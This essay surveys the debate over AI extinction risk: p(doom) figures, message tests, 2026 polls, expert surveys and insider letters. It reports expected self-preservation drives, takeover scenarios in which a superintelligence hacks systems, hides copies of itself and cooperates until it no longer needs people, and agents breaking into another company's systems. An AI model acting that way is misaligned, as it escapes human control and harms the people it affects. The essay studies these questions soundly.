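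On the day of the attack, Andreessen wrote on X that people who spread "an apocalypse cult" bear "moral and legal responsibility for violence committed by their followers". He added a photograph of Charles Manson, the cult leader whose followers committed several murders in 1969.

Advocates of AI safety overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky said that "only law can prevent extinction", and partly blamed accelerationists. Moreno-Gama had been a member of the online chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to Artvoice, PauseAI banned him after the news broke and said that violence "is antithetical to everything we stand for". Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker might have played a role, but also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

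The comparison with Manson is poor. Manson was convicted of murder because he directed his followers to kill, and nobody has produced evidence that Yudkowsky or PauseAI directed anyone. In the United States, speech that encourages violence generally loses legal protection only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A prediction that AI will kill everyone falls far short of that standard.

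Moral responsibility is harder to dismiss. It isn't surprising that someone might consider violence if they sincerely believe a few executives are about to kill every child on Earth, and a person who spreads that belief can foresee that a few listeners will consider it. Part of Yudkowsky's answer is practical. He argues that killing one executive would leave the other companies and countries free to continue, so only an enforceable law would help. This is a good argument, but telling a frightened reader that violence is useless is a weaker prohibition than telling them it is wrong. PauseAI's statement rules out violence on principle.

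A warning isn't wrong just because the speaker can foresee that it might provoke someone. If it were, nobody could accuse a company of selling a deadly product. It is reasonable to expect speakers to be accurate about the odds, to avoid presenting individuals as targets, and to reject violence before an attack as well as after one. The same standard applies to Andreessen, who has written that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI are a form of murder. A reader who took that literally could conclude that people campaigning for a pause are murderers.

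## How numbers and extinction warnings affect audiences

A speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may want to sound rigorous, admit ignorance, or show others in the field where they stand, but listeners may interpret the number differently. Critics and members of the AI safety movement have strong opinions about how such numbers affect audiences, but most experiments have tested the effect of extinction warnings rather than the effect of the numbers.

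### Numbers as a source of authority

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined what academic papers about existential risk from AI take for granted. On September 27, 2024, they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for publications that mention AI along with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". The search returned 233 results, 45 of them duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers in full, with at least two of the three reviewers reading each one.

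Calculations of probabilities, dates and acceptable levels of risk are "very widespread" in these papers, according to a close reading that did not count them. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another puts the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 percent and assumes that AGI would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Several papers take their dates from the same survey of AI researchers, so their estimates are not independent.

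Bareis and colleagues describe the numbers as "technologies of distance", a phrase they borrow from the historian Theodore Porter. A number seems independent of the person who produced it, so it sounds precise and impartial, and anyone who states one looks like an expert who can calculate the future. They also think such numbers imply a duty to act. If a paper claims a measure would cut the risk by a given percentage, readers will tend to conclude that somebody ought to take it.

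This is an interpretation, and Bareis and colleagues present it as one. They didn't test how any reader reacted, and they are openly critical of the literature they reviewed. Much of the debate takes place in blogs and books, which they left out, so the public has probably seen very few of the 81 papers they reviewed.

Porter's idea fits an engineer's failure rate better than it fits a p(doom). The failure rate is persuasive partly because another engineer who followed the same procedure would get roughly the same result. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20 percent has no such procedure behind it. Newspapers print it because Hinton said it, and the number gets at least as much authority from him as it gives him.

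A number also does not always imply a duty to act. One reviewed paper gives a speculative estimate that AI agents built on language models could reduce the likelihood of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. If precise figures impress people, this one would help someone who wants to continue building AI.

### Why insiders ask for p(doom), and why some want to stop

People who use the term "p(doom)" have more modest purposes. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends it as a quick way to work out what to discuss with someone at a leading AI company. If that person says less than 1 percent, the conversation should start with the basic arguments. If they say 80 percent, the two already agree on the big picture and can discuss what someone in that job should do. The post concedes that the number isn't very useful between people who both know the basics.

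It also says that someone who answers below 1 percent is probably unfamiliar with the arguments or "maybe dumb in some ways". Yann LeCun's answer is below 0.01 percent, and he has argued about the subject in public for years, so unfamiliarity can't explain every low answer. The remark shows how easily people can use a question meant to locate a disagreement to judge who is worth listening to.

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King objects that the term is a shibboleth, a word that marks who belongs to a group. He says people who worry about AI celebrate when somebody powerful uses it, and some give a high number to fit in. In his account, opponents label worried people "doomers", and can then dismiss them all as soon as one makes a bad argument.

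Yudkowsky compares a person's p(doom) to an astrological sign. He spent two decades telling people to stop trading predicted dates for AGI at parties, and he thinks p(doom) now serves the same purpose. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he adds that most people have never been trained in calibration (matching your confidence to how often you turn out to be right), which they would need for their answer to be meaningful.

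He also describes these figures as "pretty rough log-odds", and thinks forcing your intuitions into those terms may do "violence to your own mind". Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, the step from 0.1 to 1 percent is about as large as the step from 50 to 90 percent, because each makes the odds nine or ten times higher. A newspaper reader would see the first step as trivial and the second as dramatic.

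Several readers disagreed with Yudkowsky. One asked why putting a number on a question should make it harder to think about, since numbers let you check whether your beliefs are consistent. Another found the complaint odd coming from someone so confident that AI will be catastrophic. A third traced the habit of giving numbers to Yudkowsky's own essay about humanity's remote chances of success. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute figure.

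Yudkowsky's suggested replacement, asking people for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, also has problems. One reader compared it to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for the next 50 years, which no policy could guarantee. Another asked whether Yudkowsky meant a policy that leaves a 50 percent chance of extinction, 10 percent, 1 percent or none, which brings back the probability he was trying to avoid.

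The AI researcher Neel Nanda declines to give his number because he isn't confident in it and thinks the custom of asking for such numbers on the spot "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread recommends the less drastic option of giving a range, which admits uncertainty without using words like "probably".

### Whether a number persuades or puts people off

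King thinks numbers make warnings less persuasive, nearly the opposite of what Bareis and colleagues suggest. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, as they do the claim that AI might kill everyone, so someone who hears both at once can easily reject them together. He points out that campaigners raised the alarm about climate change and nuclear war without putting subjective probabilities at the center of their case. He would tell a general audience that "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology", and get people used to probabilities on harmless subjects first, such as a 60 percent chance of going to a party.

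A commenter replied that this wording invites the answer that every technology is risky and we're still here, and that it is hard to get further without talking about probabilities. The commenter also thought the belief that AI may well kill everyone is a much stronger tribal marker than the term. King calls his post "complete speculation", and the reply isn't based on data either.

Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that gives some people a warning with no number and others the same warning with "1 percent" or "10 percent" added, then asks everyone how credible the speaker was and what they would support. A number should make the speaker more credible if Bareis and colleagues are right, but often less credible if King is right. Varying the speaker as well would show whether a number helps an unknown researcher as much as it helps Hinton.

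The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is at best weak evidence of how numbers and warnings affect audiences. His post accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and gave no odds. It drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, so a warning without a number, in almost King's words, could spread very widely. But Axios adds that the post became far more explosive after Evan Hubinger backed it and put the odds above 10 percent. People may have reacted to his senior position at Anthropic rather than his number.

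### What 10 percent means inside and outside a laboratory

In an AI laboratory, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The researcher doesn't expect a catastrophe but knows too little to rule one out. Outside the laboratory, almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

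People outside AI labs are used to risk figures like those for airliners, which come from tests and are compared with an official limit. When they hear of a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI, they will naturally assume that somebody measured it and that it exceeded the limit. But the figure can't come from tests, because the system doesn't exist yet.

A listener who thinks a 10 percent estimate of extinction expresses more than uncertainty is wrong about where the number came from, but may still be right about what to do. A regulator wouldn't certify an aircraft if its maker had no idea whether the wings would hold. A researcher who explains that the 10 percent only expresses uncertainty corrects the misunderstanding but gives no one a reason to go ahead. A company like Anthropic has a better argument for going ahead, which is that others will build the technology regardless, but that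 argument doesn't depend on how people interpret the number.

Listeners also wonder about the speaker's motives. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and many people took it as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Those who suspect marketing have a reason to discount the figure, even if Hubinger sincerely believes it.

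### Extinction against jobs and children

The main finding of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is that extinction is a weak campaign message. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand stronger rules on AI, including rules against catastrophic risks, so they are not trying to discredit people who worry about extinction.

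An online survey of 1,063 people in the United States on October 20 and 21, 2025, was meant to find out which messages would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. It used 18 messages of similar length written for the survey, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and the least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

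Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and did best among 18-to-24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth. The three messages about children all did well, while those about mental health varied a lot. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning people picked its messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

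Each theme had only three messages, so poor wording could have lowered extinction's ranking in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages. The method also forces people to choose, so one theme has to come last even if people found all six compelling. The results support the claim that extinction is less compelling than jobs, but not the stronger claim that it is "ineffective". Saying a message is compelling is also much easier than calling a representative. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely connected this to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

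Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond poorly to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They have no direct evidence that any of this happens with AI. The last explanation fits their results best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than extinction messages, perhaps because people have seen what such weapons can do. The television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, had a large effect in 1983, when many viewers still remembered the Second World War.

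They advise campaigning about jobs and children first. A scandal over a chatbot and a teenager's suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that it could just as well end with age limits on chatbots. Voters who supported a law to protect children may also feel misled if they learn that its backers were mostly thinking about extinction.

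### What a longer argument can do

An audience that has chosen to listen for an evening is easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, matched the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

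Afterwards, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent, and 96 percent of attendees agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The 70 percent is conditional on nobody impeding AI development, so it isn't comparable to an overall p(doom). Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it. People also became more confident in their answers, especially those who had raised their estimates.

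The pattern is plausible, since the experts had presumably heard most of the arguments before. It also fits the 2022 persuasion tournament, in which months of debate changed few minds. But people who go to a talk about a book with that title aren't typical of the public, and some may have given the answers they thought the organizers wanted. A survey taken right after the talk also can't show whether the effect lasted a month.

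The Harvard result is compatible with the message test. An argument can convince people that a danger is real without making it the one they would choose to sign a petition about, and a single sentence is too short to make the argument. Neither study isolates the effect of a number, because everyone in the Harvard study attended the same event and Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

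Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, or from the power of the companies that build it. Bareis and colleagues make a version of this argument. Politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on one possible future leaves them less for other problems.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, comparing how different portrayals of AI's risks affected what people worried about, according to DIZH, a digitalization program run by Zurich's universities. People who had just seen dramatic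 warnings were still very concerned about present problems. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

This is good evidence against the psychological version of the claim, from a far larger sample than in the other studies. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time, but a legislative committee that uses its only hearing of the month on one has no hearing left for the other. To test whether institutions neglect one subject for the other, researchers would have to follow hearings, research budgets and news coverage over several years and see whether one gets less attention as the other gets more.

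The message test supports the same conclusion as the Zurich experiments. Its respondents did have to choose between themes, and they chose jobs and children over extinction. At least among the general public, concern about extinction doesn't seem to be displacing concern about present harms.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a CBS/YouGov poll, found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects. General distrust of technology companies could explain this correlation, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that worrying about one AI risk makes people worry less about others.

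### Polls since September 2026

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI and extinction in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, and the results look very different at first. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction in a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

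Most of the difference probably comes from how worried someone had to be to be counted. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that the Politico figure combines 17 percent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. The first two groups add up to 37 percent, close to the ABC result.

| Poll | Answer | Share of US adults |
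|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico, September 13–15 | A significant risk or near-certainty | 37% |
| ABC News and Washington Post, published in October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |

The Common Dreams headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* counts everyone who chose "moderate" as afraid. A person could choose that answer after hearing researchers put the risk at 10 percent, without being afraid. The answers can't be converted into a p(doom) because nobody knows what probability a respondent has in mind when choosing "moderate" or "high".

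Extinction ranked below other dangers in the ABC poll, as it had in the message test. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54 percent that it would increase inequality. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. Most people in the CBS poll worried that AI might act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people using it to harm others. Quinnipiac University found the same.

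More people support slowing AI down than believe it poses a high risk of extinction. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). If this poll and the ABC one are comparable, at least 31 percent of Americans, nearly half of that 64 percent, think AI is developing too fast but don't see a high risk of extinction. They may be worried about jobs or hacking, or they may consider even a moderate risk of extinction too much.

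Support for a slowdown also depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue. Very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. But when Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73 percent said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Many people apparently want both safety and a lead over other countries, so a poll that asks about only one will make their views look more settled than they are.

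It is unclear how much the September warnings changed anyone's mind. In the Reuters poll, which ended on September 20, 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point change could easily be chance. It could also be a reaction to OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems over the summer, which gave people a more concrete worry than a probability.

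People who tell a pollster that AI should slow down may still base their vote on other issues. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey in five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The polls described here asked about AI directly, so their results can't show whether AI has moved up that list.

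## How AI researchers have responded

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but most think the possibility deserves some attention. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still need people working on it.

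### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that program.

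People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control that no one gave them, and to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

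| Statement | Share of all respondents who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
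| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The averages are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field calls the two sets of beliefs distinct world views, but the correlations show only that certain answers tend to go together. Many respondents could hold some beliefs from each set, and the academics' averages are mostly close to the middle of the scale. The safety researchers seem to agree with each other much more, but there were very few of them. There were probably seven, since every average that Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh.

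Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any goal will try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. According to the abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Another idea was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term, 15 percent thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

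Field suggests, based on results like these, that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated is only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Part of that correlation may come from the handful of safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who thinks AI is just a tool has little reason to read about how it might resist being turned off.

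Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term. About half expected self-preservation drives to emerge, even though most were unfamiliar with the name for the argument. A skeptic could also reverse Field's reasoning and argue that the most worried participants, who knew slightly less about practical machine learning, may be worried because they don't know how the systems work.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants liked Russell's text best, but none of the texts clearly changed their views. This is weak evidence against the idea that better information would bring researchers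 together, because the reading took only five minutes and only 87 people got that far.

### Where two arguments part ways

*Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 study by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, looks for the specific claims that divide people. It analyzes what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks. The September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes.

They used language models to break every opinion into its premises and sort these into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and chose the final version. The models also filled in premises that speakers had left unsaid. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, since it would require enormously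 complex software to stay free of bugs forever. The models added the unstated premise, which his argument depends on, that nobody has ever kept any complex software permanently free of bugs.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. The researchers used the models to look for the root of each conflict, a disagreement that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

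| Type of premise | Share of what speakers said or assumed | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

The two sides spend a lot of time on present facts but mostly disagree about how AI will develop and what it will cause. Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure. When the researchers grouped the causal arguments, the main division was between people who think engineers can design AI without dangerous drives and people who think such drives will emerge anyway. This closely matches Field's division between tools and agents. The Forecasting Research Institute's small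 groups of skeptics and worried experts also differed mainly over how events would unfold.

The low figure for values needs careful interpretation because the podcast guests were mostly discussing whether AI is dangerous, and hardly anyone defends extinction. Values matter more when people decide what to give up to reduce the risk, as in Häggström's dispute with Bostrom over an early launch, and a study of opinions about the danger will miss much of that disagreement. The method is also limited because a guest who makes many arguments appears in many pairs, and because Fridman chose the guests. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the check didn't cover whether the models classified the disagreements correctly.

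### Checkpoints and priorities

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in July 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement, is one of the most careful arguments against treating extinction as a priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could conceivably wipe out humanity, but they think this is very unlikely and that people would see the danger coming. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. The other three work at Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, so researchers disagree about the risk even within one institute.

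Richards and colleagues argue that one species drives another extinct by taking its resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. Intelligence isn't decisive, since the spread of plants probably helped cause one of Earth's mass extinctions. AI can't do any of these things alone, they argue, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centers. A superintelligence would understand that it depends on people, as we depend on the plants that make our oxygen, and would try to keep them alive. To do without us, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each would take years to build, giving people a chance to stop, which the researchers call a checkpoint.

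Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that checkpoints are of little use once a superintelligence exists. It could hack into the systems it needed, persuade people to help, hide copies of itself, and become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would itself be a disaster. They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build it at all, more promising. But people would have to recognize that a system is dangerous before they finish it, and then agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause requested in the open letter of March 2023.

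The reply is more convincing about the earlier checkpoint than the later ones. Skill at hacking and persuasion isn't enough to build a chip factory, and Swoboda and colleagues more or less define superintelligence as something that would overcome such obstacles. But an AI that needs people could cooperate until it no longer needs them. AI's physical dependence on people, which Richards and colleagues describe, is a good reason to doubt a takeover within months. It protects people for longer only if they notice the problem and are willing to give up profitable automation.

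Richards and colleagues also compare the demand that extinction risk take priority to Pascal's wager. They argue that if you treat extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero outweighs every other problem, and you ought to bomb data centers. They suspect that most AI researchers don't want that, or even nuclear-style regulation, and infer that these researchers don't really believe the risk is plausible. But a researcher can think the risk is 5 percent and still oppose bombing, because bombing has risks of its own.

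Their practical point about attention is stronger. Governments can pass only a limited number of laws, and a rule written for superintelligence may conflict with other aims. For example, limiting the open release of models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some such trade-offs may exist, but they find little evidence that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from present harms. The experiments at the University of Zurich also found no such effect on the public.

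Other critics say the real danger is human weakness. In their view, people may use AI maliciously, trust it too much or regulate it badly, and governments can work on these familiar failings without studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this claim is either false or trivial. They argue that several research groups could produce something dangerous when others combine their results, even if none of the groups behaves badly. If a critic calls that a human failing too, then every technological disaster comes from human failings, and someone still has to study the extreme cases to find out which failings matter.

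### Who gains from alarm

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote that paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. Many critics apply this kind of scrutiny to the AI companies, asking what the companies gain by warning people about their own products.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, lists several incentives for warning about AI doom in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Companies that train large models can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors, especially those that release models openly. Investors may conclude that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings also bring attention and let companies or legislators present themselves as saviors. Ng also describes a gradual process in which someone is praised for a mild remark, says something stronger, and then feels obliged to remain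 consistent.

But Ng adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about what a policy would do. That difficulty also limits how much a reader can conclude from the rest of his letter. He discloses that he strongly favors open-source AI.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of advertising future dangers to make present ones look small. Kayser-Bril considers this a new tactic, unlike that of tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating a law on AI, and politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. Letters then appeared warning about loss of control and extinction. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement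 and praising the companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken much of the law.

Most of the evidence here is timing. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept using it than agreed on the plan in secret. That is plausible for some of them, but he attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, when a nonprofit published it and many academics signed it. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries with political power have usually played down their risks, and that playing them up could easily bring more regulation. They also cite OpenAI employees who complained to a US regulator in 2024 that the company's agreements illegally kept staff from reporting safety problems. This complaint supports their argument less than it seems to, because a company could welcome talk of a distant superintelligence and still want to suppress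 reports about the product it sells today.

Gebru and Torres are more concerned with ideology than with profit. In their paper on the TESCREAL movements, they argue that the goal of building AGI is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that tradition are still widespread among people pursuing it. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while companies talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. Gebru's institute also studies the badly paid workers AI depends on, according to Time.

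Much of Gebru and Torres's argument is history, and an idea's history can't show whether the idea is true. But their final recommendation doesn't depend on that history. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can write safety procedures for a tool when they know what it is for. This is very hard to do for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Like Yudkowsky, they think nobody should be trying to build such a machine now, but their reasons are almost entirely different from his.

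The usual answer to the charge of self-interest is that some people have made sacrifices to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation and complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. These sacrifices are good evidence that the people who made them are sincere, but they don't show that those people are right or that the executives who stayed are free of self-interest.

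A speaker's motives matter more when the listener has to take more on trust. When a chief executive puts the risk at 25 percent without explaining why, the estimate is only as reliable as that person's judgment and honesty, so it is fair to ask what they stand to gain. Their motives matter much less if they describe an accident that outsiders have investigated.

### How the safety community makes knowledge

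Sociologists and historians have also asked how researchers who study AI risk came to find one another's claims convincing. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and has its own ways of producing knowledge. This community grew from the early 2000s out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk.

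Ahmed and her colleagues examine four ways this community produces knowledge and recruits members: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of what she read there, and keeps up with safety papers posted on the same forums. By then, the community has shaped both her career and her idea of good evidence. Funding helped the community grow, including grants from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

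Ahmed makes the point more sharply in the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, whose notes describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency", with much of that urgency rooted in American fear that China will build AGI first. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she argues that familiar stories about AI, such as an AI race and an existential threat, help determine what governments fund.

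Estimates of existential risk from AI aren't independent, partly because many experts read the same forums and move between the same employers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems by building an intellectual community outside universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

Some in the community have invited and answered criticism. The Future Fund contest that Alex Bates entered rewarded people for challenging the fund's own view, and the *AI 2027* forecasters answered titotal's blog post within weeks, faster than most journals would have published a reply. But this criticism comes only from people willing to read very long posts about a danger they may not believe in. Not everyone in the community is motivated by fear of China, either. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty that would stop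 advanced AI development in America too, which people who mainly wanted America to win would be unlikely to support.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 a different group of insiders issued a warning called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it, including Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic founders. The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that within a day or so the statement had over 1,200 signers and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

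The letter argues from a trend. Its signers write that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that this might speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems. Competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they don't call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary.

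The letter makes a much more specific demand than the one-sentence statement of 2023, but it is much vaguer about what is at stake, giving no odds and not mentioning extinction. It also reads a little like an answer to Richards and colleagues, who had said that people would notice the checkpoints on the way to disaster. The signers think the automation of AI research may be one of those checkpoints, and that nobody yet has the means to stop at it.

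Signing probably took less courage than in 2024, when employees were asking for protection from their own employers. Sam Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company's endorsement is consistent with a corporate campaign, as a critic might argue, but also with a company that would like to slow down, fears losing its position, and so asks the government for rules that bind everyone.

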